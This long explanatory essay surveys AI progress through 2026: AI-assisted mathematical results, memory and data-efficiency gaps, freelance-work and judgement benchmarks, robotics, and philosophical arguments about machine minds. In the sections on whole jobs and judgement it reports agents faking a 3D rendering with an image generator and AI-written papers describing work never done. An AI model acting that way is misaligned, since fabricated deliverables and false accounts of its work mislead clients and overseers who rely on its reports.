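In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each published an AI-generated algorithm that beats this limit. Lance Fortnow gives the new bound in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on the blog he shares with Bill Gasarch. Apart from a much smaller factor, the number of steps is at most

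2^(O(n log log n / √log n))

where O hides a fixed multiplier. As n grows, log log n / √log n shrinks towards zero, so the cost of each extra guest gets closer and closer to nothing. No fixed c can survive that, so ETH is false. OpenAI also published a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every logical step.

Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, explains how Anthropic's version works. The algorithm turns the party problem into a sum over a network in which every point connects to every other. Each connection carries a string of bits, and each point has a table that turns the bits on its connections into a number. For each possible setting of all the bits, you multiply the numbers from all the points. The answer is the sum of these products, but adding them one by one would take far too long.

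The algorithm gets around this by splitting the sum into terms that are added or subtracted, each of which takes little computation when calculated in its own order. It then merges groups of points, which leaves a problem of the same form, and repeats the process. Each extra round squares the number of points in the network and multiplies the exponent per bit by about 1/√2. Four rounds therefore cut the exponent to a quarter, but they turn a network of four points into one of about four billion. This trade-off produces the √log n in the formula and is also why nobody will use the algorithm.

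In the simplest case Majdoddin considers, with as many rules as guests, Anthropic's original version beats the best known methods only when there are more than about 2^33,858 rules. He lowered that threshold to 2^420, still far more than the roughly 2^266 atoms in the observable universe. Claude models helped by searching the literature and developing proofs, while he chose the questions.

Retrieval can't account for this result. Hundreds if not thousands of results assumed that ETH was true, according to *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026), so a system that repeated what it had read would have said that ETH was probably true. There was some published doubt. Ryan Williams of MIT was a prominent sceptic, and he told AFP that he felt vindicated (*Shock, vindication, regret*, The Standard, 2026). But doubting ETH is much easier than finding an algorithm that refutes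 it, and the literature contained no such algorithm.

Both companies' models seem unlikely to have seen an unpublished human solution, because their algorithms are quite different. Majdoddin proved limits on how far anyone can improve methods like Anthropic's, and those limits do not apply to OpenAI's. If both models had memorised the same proof, they would probably have produced the same algorithm.

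The models did use known ideas. People had already studied networks of this kind and found ways to break a crowded 3-SAT problem into many sparser ones. But human mathematicians also build proofs from methods they have learned, so if that counts as recall, recall does not distinguish machines from people. Whether a system that can do this understands what it is doing, which the philosopher John Searle denied of computer programs in general, is a separate question.

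The refutation is narrower than some headlines suggested. Fortnow notes that it gives no faster method for the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities. Brunner and colleagues show that most results based on ETH still hold in a slightly weaker form under a hypothesis from 1990. Human experts have also found simpler proofs that ETH is false. Two appeared within days, and a month later Cook (2026) described another in *An elementary refutation of ETH*.

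The most famous result of the year was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859. The hypothesis states that, apart from some easy cases, all the inputs at which the zeta function equals zero lie on a single line. This sharply limits how irregularly the prime numbers can spread out. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with Claude. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* describes the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, and independent mathematicians confirmed it with several proof-checkers the next day.

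Alpöge and Claude worked on the proof together. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. PopCrush's *Mathematician Claims AI Helped Crack Math's Most Infamous Unsolved Problem* quotes him as writing that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof therefore doesn't show what Claude could have done alone, but it is unlikely to have come from stored text. Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, had said in March that a proof would need either a new type of mathematics or a link between areas that nobody had connected.

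### Is it just search?

A weaker version of the recall view could still explain success in mathematics and programming, which are unusual because a computer can check the answers. Perhaps a model trained on a vast amount of text makes millions of attempts, and the checker keeps the one that works. Success would then require a large memory and a lot of electricity, but no real ability to deal with something new.

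Some AI results come close to this description. Google's AlphaEvolve uses a language model to write programs, scores them automatically, keeps the best and prompts the model to improve them. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that mathematicians tried it on 67 problems. It improved slightly on the best known solution in 23, matched it in 36 and fell short in the other eight. A score helps this kind of search a great deal because it shows when failed attempts are getting closer.

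A proof-checker gives much less guidance. It can confirm that each step follows from the last, but not that the steps lead anywhere useful. Suppose a proof takes 100 steps and there are ten reasonable choices at each one. That makes 10^100 possible sequences. Sixty agents, each trying a thousand sequences a second for a week, would get through fewer than 10^11. Search can make up for some poor choices, but the agents will succeed only if the model is good at choosing which steps to try, and in an unsolved problem nobody has written down which steps those are.

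The tests without written steps come closer to removing search. GPT-6 Astra had to put its answer at the start of its reply, so it couldn't write out one approach, reject it and try another. It still solved more than half the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles and 77% of the competition maths problems. It did badly at sudoku and KenKen, which people usually solve by trying a number and seeing whether it leads to a contradiction. So search matters much more for some problems than for others.

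A network can do more computation than a single lookup before it writes anything. When the researchers added a count from 1 to 500 to the end of each competition maths problem, Astra's score rose by about 12 percentage points. The numbers contained no hints, but they gave the network more positions at which to calculate. The researchers estimate that, without written steps, Astra has an even chance of solving problems that take a person between 15 and 40 minutes, compared with about three minutes for GPT-5.5. That estimate is rough because Astra got nearly everything right on ten of the tests, so the researchers had to add ten imaginary tests of longer problems and assume it would fail them all to get a sensible figure.

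The weaker claim is still partly right, because all of these problems were well defined and had definite answers. Developers can train a model on millions of problems if a program can check the answers, which probably explains why AI has advanced fastest in mathematics and code. Understanding AI raises the possibility that a model could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. That would mean these systems generalise only in some fields, which is a serious limit for poorly defined work, but they would still be doing more than recall.

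### What memory and parallel running do explain

Memory explains much of these systems' breadth. If a proof depends on connecting two distant areas of mathematics, it helps to have read both, and few people have. In August 2026 Claude proved that at least 67.2% of the zeta function's zeros lie on Riemann's line, up from 41.6%, and its proof drew on decades of earlier research. But what a model has learned can also get in the way. Anthropic (2026) reports that Claude was sceptical of this result at first and needed some encouragement, possibly because it had learned from its training material that open problems are hard and that AI is limited.

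Much of the speed comes from running many agents in parallel. *Anthropic's Unreleased Claude Model Achieves Breakthrough on Riemann Hypothesis* reports that the August result took 60 sub-agents and 31 million fragments of text over several days. That is roughly 23 million words, which would take a person typing 40 words a minute almost five years of full-time work. In October, OpenAI released 706 mathematical results at once, more than any one research group could have produced in that time.

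The two advantages explain most of what AlphaEvolve did. Javier Gómez-Serrano, one of the mathematicians who tested it, said that an expert in the right area might have obtained any one of its results in a few months. At three months each, an expert would need nearly 17 years for the 67 problems and would have to know several areas of mathematics.

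## What can people still do that machines cannot?

People can still learn lasting lessons from experience, pick up a language from far less text than a model needs, and handle objects they have never seen before. They also seem better at judging which research ideas are worth pursuing. Some of these gaps are closing quickly. In October 2025 the best AI agent could do about 2.5% of freelance projects as well as a professional, and thirteen months later the best agent could do 40%.

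### Lasting memory

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test that compares AI with a well-educated adult on ten mental abilities, each worth 10 points. The test leaves out physical skill. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%.

| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
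| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Long-term memory storage means keeping new information from recent experience. A tester might explain a new format for balance sheets on Monday and ask the system to use it on Thursday, or ask about the plot of a film it saw last weekend. Both models scored zero in this area, though most adults would find such tasks easy.

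GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, and its worst result was in memory. If computers seemed smart because they remember perfectly, as the sceptical view holds, memory should have been its best subject. GPT-5 also did poorly at retrieval, where it earned 4 points for recalling things fluently but none of the 4 available for avoiding false memories, which AI researchers call hallucinations.

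GPT-5's total score of 57% understates the problem. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects that an average can hide a near-total failure in one ability. Multiplying the ten scores instead of adding them would give GPT-5 a zero. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves warn that a system could score 90% and still have a form of amnesia.

Developers have mostly worked around the problem since then. OpenAI's coding agents used to summarise their work whenever the context window filled up, and each summary could lose details such as why a fix had failed. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the new model can keep notes across windows and search earlier windows for anything the notes omit. Models are also getting better at using notes. When Anthropic let its models keep files while playing *Slay the Spire*, a card game that takes many attempts to master, the files helped Claude Fable 5 three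 times as much as they helped the older Claude Opus 4.8.

AI models still lose a lot of useful information when they rely on their own notes. On ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% when it carried forward only the notes it chose to keep, and 99.9% when the software preserved its earlier reasoning, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

One difficulty for an AI agent is predicting what will matter later. After six months with an accountant, a human assistant knows which clients send their receipts late and which figures the accountant always checks twice. Nobody told her to remember this, and she doesn't have to look it up. An agent would have to identify each pattern, write it down, and later recognise when to search its notes.

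Retraining could put such knowledge into the weights. Companies release new versions of their models every few months, but the training data doesn't include the habits of one accountant's clients. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest adding a small module that keeps adjusting the model's weights as it gains experience. But a network that trains on new material tends to lose some of what it learned before, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in January 2026 that continual learning "has not been cracked yet", as Kantrowitz (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI’s Next Breakthroughs*.

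The workarounds are improving fast. In 2025 Hendrycks and colleagues thought that long context windows would fail on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context. A year later, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* describes a model that can run loosely defined engineering work for days. Learning a job over several months is probably a different problem. Networks can absorb new experience through training, but developers still lack a reliable way to do this continually without damaging what a network already knows. More computing power alone may not provide one. This will matter less if models can do most jobs by keeping good notes.

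### Learning from little data

A child hears fewer than 100 million words by about age 13, according to the organisers of BabyLM, a yearly contest to train language models on no more text than that. Someone who hears and reads 30,000 words a day for 20 years takes in about 220 million words. The model in the earlier example trained on 20 trillion fragments of text, or roughly 15 trillion words, which is nearly 70,000 times as many as that person takes in.

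This gap has grown because developers found that more text makes better models. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 300 billion fragments of text in 2020. Four years later, Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion, 50 times as many.

The comparison is a little unfair to the models, which learn law, chemistry and dozens of languages from all that text. Children also learn from what they see. If the eyes send the brain roughly two megabytes a second, a four-year-old who has been awake for 16,000 hours has taken in about 115 terabytes, more than the 80 terabytes of text in the example. But children born blind also learn to talk and reason, so sight can't be the main explanation.

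Evolution may give people a head start. If so, the head start must consist mostly of ways of learning, because the whole human genome fits in less than 800 megabytes, and much of it has nothing to do with the brain.

A model needs an enormous amount of data to acquire its general abilities, but once trained, it can learn some new things as quickly as a person. ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of the levels in ARC-AGI-3, although the games were new to it. The model had its training to draw on, just as the human players had decades of experience.

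Published figures do not show the gap in training data between people and machines closing. Of all the gaps, this one seems most likely to come from a missing principle, because the brain may use a learning method that nobody has identified, as Hinton suspects. The gap matters little where text is plentiful, but much more for a disease with forty known patients or an old factory machine that only two people know how to fix.

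### Whole jobs

An exam question usually takes minutes and has one right answer, while paid work can take days and has to satisfy a client. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) therefore tested AI agents on 240 projects that professional freelancers had already completed, including animations, product designs, architectural plans and data analysis. The median project took the freelancer about eleven and a half hours and cost $200.

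The agent receives the client's written brief and accompanying files, and must deliver finished work, such as a video or a 3D model. Human reviewers then compare this with the freelancer's version. The agent passes if they think a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good. It gets no partial credit, so an agent that does nine-tenths of a project but leaves the video without sound fails.

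In October 2025 the best agent passed 2.5% of the projects. Mazeika later called the agents' work from that time "complete garbage" in IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*. A year after the October 2025 result, the leading models passed about a fifth of the projects. Anthropic reports 21.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for GPT-6 Astra. Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, reached 41.3%, up from 17.9% for the previous version.

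The best score therefore doubled about every three months. That pace can't last much longer, because one more doubling would take the score past 80%, and the last projects may be the hardest.

Better vision may explain part of the latest jump. GPT-5 scored zero for visual reasoning in the tests by Hendrycks and colleagues, which include mentally rotating and folding shapes, as designers and animators routinely do. Fable 5.2 scored 73.4% on a test of reading charts, up from 44.8% for Fable 5.1.

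Even so, few clients would keep a freelancer who failed three projects in five. If each project independently had a 41% chance of success, a client who ordered five would have about a 1% chance of getting acceptable results on all of them. But the failures probably cluster in certain kinds of work, so an agent might be much more reliable for some clients than for others. Clients also have to watch for fakes. For example, Mazeika's team noticed that an agent might use an image generator to fake a 3D rendering.

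The index also leaves out part of most jobs. The agent gets a written brief, so it doesn't have to find out over several meetings what the client really wants, or talk the client out of a bad idea. But the agents of late 2026 are language models with tools, like those of 2025, so the sixteenfold improvement didn't require a new kind of machine. This suggests that most of the gap is a matter of degree.

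### Judgement

Judgement is harder to test, because experts often disagree about the right answer. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, tried to avoid this problem by looking for cases on which experts agree. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals for research into AI safety, and asked ten researchers in the field to score them from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each proposal alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

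The finished test consists of 92 pairs of proposals. In each pair, a researcher who felt strongly confident had scored one proposal at least two points above the other, and the model has to pick the higher-scored one. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would make the same choice as the original researcher 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5 picked the higher-scored proposal 60% of the time, and almost all the other models were close to the 50% expected from guessing.

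Models released after Fable 5 did no better. Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leading models on general tests of agents. With only 92 pairs, luck can move a score by about ten points, so Baig and colleagues caution against ranking the models by their results. But the scores show no sign of the rapid improvement that the same companies' models show on other tests.

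Some of the models' mistakes look fixable. Baig and colleagues found that swapping the order of two proposals could change a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. The models also gave too much weight to whether a proposal answered the question that prompted it, despite instructions not to focus on this. Removing the question improved their accuracy by 17 points on the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same question. More reasoning helped Fable 5, which scored only 48% at its lowest reasoning setting.

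The human standard is also uncertain. Before the discussions, researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time. A reader of the *TASTE* announcement on LessWrong calculated that they had about ten minutes for each proposal. The test measures whether a model agrees with experts' fairly quick opinions, and the experts might be wrong about which proposals would lead to good research.

Models do much better when experiments can correct them. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) gave each model a fixed problem in AI research and let it design one experiment after another, while a separate agent wrote the code. The best human expert needed about 2.3 times as much computing as Claude Opus 5.5 to reach the same result, and cost about 30 times as much. There were only eight tasks, so the 2.3 figure is uncertain and could be as low as 1.15. The leading models' computing efficiency has doubled about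 every three months since December 2025, while their final scores have doubled only about every 15 months.

Agents struggle when they have to choose their own direction. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* gave agents the main questions from two unpublished papers, along with six days and thousands of dollars. The researchers who wrote those papers rejected both results. The agents had proposed some directions that impressed the researchers, but soon dropped them on the basis of poor or artificial data. An AI reviewer had pointed out many of the same faults during the work, and the agents responded by adding caveats to their existing work. They finished with more than half of their budget for running the models unspent.

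Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them. But a larger test at Carnegie Mellon University had similar results, Inc. Russia reports. Nine AI systems wrote 135 papers on 15 open scientific problems, and none met every condition set by the people who posed the problems. About 114 failed a check for scientific honesty, usually because they described work that the system had not done. GPT-6 Astra graded the papers, and human scientists agreed with about two-thirds of its verdicts on quality.

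Poor judgement also causes trouble in ordinary use. OpenAI presented GPT-6 Astra as better than earlier models at judging what to do when instructions are unclear. Two months later, the blogger thezvi complained in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that the model's successor could solve extremely hard problems but struggled to work out what the user wanted.

Models are catching up quickly with people, or have already caught up, on tasks that give quick feedback on whether a choice was right, but have hardly improved on tasks that don't. This suggests that the obstacle is more a shortage of feedback than a missing principle. The shortage could last a long time, though, because it may take ten years to learn whether a line of research was worth starting.

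### Physical skill

In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it was fairly easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, but difficult or impossible to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. This became known as Moravec's paradox, because people find intelligence tests harder than perceiving and moving.

Moravec's explanation was evolutionary. Animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and the ones that did it badly left fewer descendants. People inherited the resulting skills, so they can pick a ripe plum out of a bowl without thinking. Abstract reasoning may be less than 100,000 years old. We find it hard because evolution has had little time to make us good at it, which also makes it easier for a machine to match us.

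Some AI researchers expected machines to fold laundry long before they could prove publishable theorems, and they seem to have underestimated how hard physical skills are to automate. Evolution may explain the difficulty, because it has had much longer to refine movement than mathematical reasoning. Another possible explanation is a shortage of data, since people have written down a great deal of mathematics but not what their fingers feel as they button a shirt. Vision helps to separate the two explanations because it is also very old, yet computers became good at recognising objects in photographs once researchers had millions of labelled pictures to train them on. This suggests that a shortage of data accounts for much of the difficulty.

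Robots may improve as they get more experience, and simulation can provide it cheaply because a simulated robot can drop a million cups without breaking a real one. On RoboDojo Sim, a test of robot control in simulation, Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 64.9%, compared with 27.6% for Fable 5.1 and 29.8% for GPT-6 Astra.

Real cups are harder to handle than simulated ones. They may be wet, chipped or fuller than they look, while a simulated cup has only the weight and friction that a programmer gave it. A high score in simulation is therefore weaker evidence of how a robot would perform in someone's kitchen. Driverless taxis carry paying passengers in several cities, but their developers needed well over a decade to get there, even though a taxi mainly has to avoid objects rather than handle them.

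In February 2026, Hassabis said he expected major breakthroughs in robotics within two to three years (Sharma, *Current AI systems lack consistency, continual learning, says DeepMind CEO*). The software gap seems to be closing fast and looks like a matter of degree. The hardware will probably take longer, because a company can copy a skill to a million robots overnight but still has to build the robots, with hands that can feel what they hold.

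### Hassabis's list

Hassabis has often listed what he thinks AI still lacks. In *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis*, a January 2025 interview with Kantrowitz (2025), he named reasoning, planning, long-term memory, consistency and the ability to invent scientific hypotheses. His lists from 2026 are very similar. In January he mentioned continual learning, better memory, more efficient context windows, and long-term reasoning and planning. In February he also mentioned consistency and creativity. In April he listed continual learning, planning, memory and consistency, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says AGI will hit like ten industrial revolutions*.

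Models improved a great deal between the first list and the last, possibly even at the items that appear on both. Words such as "planning" can cover almost any level of difficulty, from planning an hour's work to planning a year's, so an item can stay on the list while machines get much better at it.

Hassabis uses "consistency" to mean the absence of what he calls "jagged" intelligence. For example, he says a model can win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad and still make mistakes in elementary maths when a question is phrased a certain way. Recent models do much better on school maths, with GPT-6 Astra scoring 97% on GSM1k. But the gap has narrowed, not closed, because a model whose verdict on two research proposals changes when their order is swapped has the same fault.

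Demis Hassabis sets a higher standard for creativity. In Observer's *DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis Warns AGI Remains Years Away Despite A.I. Breakthroughs* (2026), he said that finding the right questions and hypotheses separates great scientists from good ones. The mathematical results of autumn 2026 don't meet this standard, because people had posed the questions long before. The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026) describes his "Einstein Test", which would train a system only on what people knew by 1911 to see whether it can arrive at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

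The Einstein Test would be difficult to run fairly. People had written far less by 1911 than today's models train on, so a system might fail because it had too little text rather than because it lacked creativity. But Einstein needed even less text, so the test would also depend on how well a system learns from little data.

Hassabis thinks AGI will probably take one or two more big breakthroughs, though he said in January 2026 that scaling up existing methods might be enough. Either way, he expects large models like today's to be a key part of it, and he disagrees with LeCun's view that they are a dead end. He has since moved his forecast for AGI earlier, partly because agents have progressed, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*.

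## Could a machine match the human mind in principle?

A machine could probably match the human mind in principle. The brain is a physical system, and nobody has found anything in it that a machine could not reproduce. Several well-known objections, if they are right, show only that the machine would have to differ from today's computers, or that it would perform like a person without understanding anything. There is a gap in a 2024 mathematical proof that AI can't learn to behave like people in any realistic time.

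### The physical argument

The usual argument for possibility has three premises:

1. The brain is a physical system, and everything it does results from physical processes.
2. A computation can reproduce what those processes do, accurately enough to produce the same kinds of behaviour.
3. A computer can run that computation.

If all three are true, a computer with suitable senses and limbs could do whatever a person can do.

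The evidence that the mind depends on physical processes is familiar. Alcohol impairs judgement, an anaesthetic removes consciousness, and a stroke can take away a person's speech but not their ability to sing. These effects don't prove that nothing else is involved, but nobody has found an event in the brain that needs a non-physical cause.

A computer simulation of a person's brain only has to behave as the person might have behaved. It could not predict exactly what that person will think next Tuesday, because tiny differences between the brain and the simulation would grow over time. That much precision isn't needed, since brain cells are themselves noisy, and a cup of coffee changes how they fire without making the drinker a different person. A brain has a finite number of parts, so a large enough computer could run the simulation, though the argument leaves open how large or expensive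 that computer would be.

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) argued that people will eventually be able to emulate a brain, that is, to simulate its internal processes in enough detail to reproduce its approximate patterns of behaviour. He argued that the resulting machine would be at least as intelligent as an average human. He expected this within centuries, unless something such as a nuclear war or a decision not to build it prevented it.

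Chalmers also argued from evolution, which produced human intelligence without foresight, by keeping the variations that helped animals survive and reproduce. People can plan ahead, so they should be able to produce intelligence much faster, perhaps by making programs vary and compete, or by machine learning. Chalmers doubted that anyone would succeed by writing the whole program by hand.

Evolution may have produced intelligence only through extreme luck, which weakens the evolutionary argument. Even if intelligent life arises on only one planet in a trillion trillion, everyone who wonders about it lives on one of those planets. We therefore can't infer from our own existence whether intelligence is easy to produce. Emulation avoids this problem because it starts with a brain that already exists.

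Opponents reject different steps of the argument. The philosopher J.R. Lucas denied that the human mind is a machine. The physicist Roger Penrose and the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus denied that a computer could emulate it. The philosophers John Searle and Ned Block argued that even a successful emulation might lack a mind or real intelligence.

Some people reject the first premise because they think a non-physical mind helps to control the body. Chalmers has some sympathy with the idea that consciousness is not physical, but he found little evidence that anything non-physical affects behaviour in a way a machine could not reproduce. He did not consider the question entirely settled.

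### Gödel's theorem

A formal system is a set of axioms with fixed rules for deriving theorems from them. It is consistent if nobody can use it to prove both a statement and its negation.

In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent formal system that can express a moderate amount of arithmetic leaves at least one true statement unprovable. The statement he constructed amounts to "this statement has no proof in the system", so if it had a proof, it would be false.

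In 1961 Lucas used this theorem to argue that people are not machines, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem* explains. A machine that prints theorems of arithmetic follows fixed rules, so it corresponds to a formal system and can't print that system's Gödel statement. But a person can see that the statement is true, so the person can't be that machine. If an engineer adds the statement to the machine's axioms, the new machine has its own Gödel statement, and Lucas can repeat the argument.

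The usual reply is that nobody knows whether people are consistent. A person can't tell that a system's Gödel statement is true without knowing that the system is consistent. Otherwise, she can show only that the statement is true *if* the system is consistent, and the machine can prove that too. If the machine is supposed to be a copy of Lucas's mind, he has to know that his own mind is consistent.

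There is little reason to assume this. In *The Lucas-Penrose Thesis*, a post to a mailing list for logicians, praatika (2006) points out that even eminent logicians have believed inconsistent theories. Gottlob Frege spent years trying to derive arithmetic from a system of logic, until Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in the system in 1902.

Lucas answered that human contradictions are mistakes, which people correct when they notice them. In standard logic, anything follows from a contradiction, so he thought an inconsistent machine would believe everything, which people don't. But a program doesn't have to draw every conclusion that standard logic allows. A chatbot can give two different telephone numbers for the same hotel without also stating that 1 + 1 = 3. Its answers can be inconsistent even though its processor does the underlying arithmetic correctly.

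The philosopher Paul Benacerraf also objected that you need to know a system's exact rules to construct its Gödel statement, and the rules of a human mind may be too complicated for anyone to work out. Lucas replied that other mathematicians, and even computers, could help him.

C.H. Whiteley answered Lucas more simply with the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula." Lucas would contradict himself by asserting it. Other people can see that it is true, but this does not show that they are more than machines.

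In 1994 Penrose published a more careful version. Suppose a formal system, F, captures all of a mathematician's reasoning. She believes her reasoning is sound, meaning it never proves anything false. If she assumes she is F, she can conclude that F is sound, and that it stays sound when she adds the assumption "I am F" to it. She therefore knows that the Gödel statement of this larger system is true. But she reached that conclusion by reasoning within the larger system, which can't prove the statement. Penrose concluded that no formal system can capture her reasoning.

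Chalmers thinks the weakest step is the claim that she *knows* her reasoning is sound. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map, and Percy Heawood found the mistake 11 years later. Penrose distinguished mistakes like this, which mathematicians can correct, from truths they regard as "unassailable". The computer scientist Drew McDermott replied that it was unclear what "unassailable" meant. In practice, mathematicians don't always trust their own judgement this far. They checked the 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis with several computer programs.

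Penrose also thought that consciousness depends on quantum processes in microtubules, which are tiny tubes inside cells. His argument required new physics that no computer can simulate, because a digital computer can simulate ordinary quantum mechanics, though often very slowly. S.A. Klein objected that the brain is too warm and floppy for quantum effects to influence its signals much.

Chalmers pointed out that even if Penrose is right, engineers might be able to build a machine that uses the same processes as the brain. Lucas claimed only that a mind is better than any given machine in one respect. A machine could do every job in the economy without being able to prove its own Gödel statement.

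Gödel drew a more cautious conclusion in a 1951 lecture. He said that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine or there are mathematical problems that nobody can ever solve, but his theorem doesn't settle which is true.

### The Chinese room

In 1980 Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with a rulebook written in English. People outside pass him questions in Chinese. He finds the characters in the rulebook, follows the instructions, and passes back other characters. His answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he doesn't understand a word of the conversation. Searle argued that a computer is in the same position, because it manipulates symbols without knowing what they mean.

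The best-known reply is that the man is only part of the system. The man, the rulebook and his notes may understand Chinese together, just as a brain can understand Chinese although none of its neurons does. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook, do all the work in his head and still not understand Chinese. Defenders of the reply say that the man's head would then contain a second mind, which does understand it. Talking to the room couldn't settle the disagreement, because both sides agree about every answer it would give.

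The argument therefore doesn't limit what machines can do. If the room ran a medical helpline, callers would get the same advice as from a Chinese-speaking doctor. For this reason, Chalmers measured intelligence purely by behaviour when he argued that human-level AI was possible. HLMI and FAOL also depend only on whether machines can do the work.

Searle pointed out that a computer simulation of a rainstorm doesn't make anyone wet. Simulated water lacks the effects of real water, but a proof produced by a simulated mathematician is as good as any other. Whether the simulated mathematician understands the proof or feels proud of it matters for other questions, such as whether it would be wrong to switch the simulation off.

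Block's best-known example, from 1981, is a machine that stores a sensible reply for every possible conversation of a certain length. It could pass Turing's imitation game by looking up every answer, but Block thought it would have no more intelligence than a jukebox.

Nobody could build Block's machine, though. To cover conversations of 100 words with ten possibilities for each word, it would need 10^100 entries, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Any real machine that can talk as well as a person has to work out most of its replies. Block's example shows that good answers don't logically guarantee intelligence, but it doesn't support the idea that real computers could converse this well by recall alone. Chalmers thinks a machine would have a mind if it reproduced the brain's internal computations as well as its answers, whereas Block's machine reproduces only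 the answers.

### Know-how that nobody can write down

Dreyfus's objection was about performance. He argued that people rely on practical know-how they gain by living in the world with a body, and that nobody can turn this know-how into a set of rules.

A baker, for example, stops kneading when the dough feels right. She could write down "knead for ten minutes", but that would be wrong on a humid day or with different flour. She could add rules for humidity and flour, but then she would need more rules to decide when those apply. At some point she has to judge the situation without a rule.

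AI researchers met a related difficulty called the frame problem. If a robot moves a cup of tea from the table to a shelf, the tea moves too, but the walls stay the same colour. The robot must identify which of its beliefs to update without checking them all. The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that human thought requires solving this problem, which in its general form is computationally intractable.

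The early history of AI supports Dreyfus on rules. In *Intelligence May Not Be Computable* (American Scientist, 2019), the computer scientists Peter Denning and Ted Lewis describe how programmers in the 1980s tried to turn experts' knowledge into rules. One program, XCON, chose the parts for customers' computers and saved its owner an estimated $25 million a year. But experts in most fields couldn't explain everything they knew. Cyc, a project begun in 1984, collected millions of facts and rules about everyday life, but by 2019 it had never made a program behave like a human expert.

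Neural networks largely avoid this problem, because they learn to recognise a face or continue a sentence without anyone writing down how. A digital computer still follows exact rules for multiplying and adding the weights, but those rules don't describe faces or dough. According to Chalmers, Dreyfus allowed that the brain might be a mechanical system of this kind. Dreyfus's strongest argument was against AI that reasons with explicit symbols and rules, and language models don't work that way.

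The success of learned networks doesn't resolve everything Dreyfus said about the body. A language model can learn from millions of descriptions of dough, but all of them come from people who have touched it. The slow progress of robots at jobs like folding laundry fits his view that words leave out a lot of what people know. But a robot has a body, and a network can learn from its cameras and touch sensors, so this is no reason to think a machine could never have know-how.

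It is also unclear how far intelligence depends on having a body. People born without the use of their limbs can become excellent lawyers or mathematicians, which makes it less likely that abstract thought depends on having once handled physical objects. But these people still have senses, needs and a life among other people, so their example doesn't show that a mind could do without a body altogether.

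*Mind Mechanism and Materialism* (2025) combines the arguments from Gödel, Searle, the frame problem and the body into one case against the idea that the mind is a computation. The paper is right that there are several challenges, but evidence for one doesn't necessarily support the others. Searle was willing to grant computers the everyday competence that Dreyfus thought they would never have, so if machines fail at everyday tasks, that supports Dreyfus but not Searle.

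### A proof that learning takes too long

Another objection is that, although the mind is a form of computation, nobody could find the right program in a realistic time. *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) presents this as a mathematical proof.

They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who works in better conditions than any real engineer. She can collect error-free examples of human behaviour, each pairing a situation with something a person did in it. She can use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. Her task is to find a program that fits in her computer's memory and behaves somewhat like a person.

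The standard is very low. Suppose there are 1,000 possible behaviours, and a person might show any of ten of them in a given situation. A program that chooses at random will pick one of the ten 1% of the time, and Dr. Ingenia's program only has to do slightly better. In symbols, it must satisfy

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n)

Here A(s) is what the program does in situation s, B_s is the set of human-like behaviours in that situation, B is the set of all possible behaviours, and n is the number of bits needed to describe the situation. The margin, ε(n), can shrink as situations get more complicated, but no faster than one over some fixed power of n, such as 1/n². The learning method doesn't have to work every time, as long as its chance of success also shrinks no faster than one over some fixed power of n.

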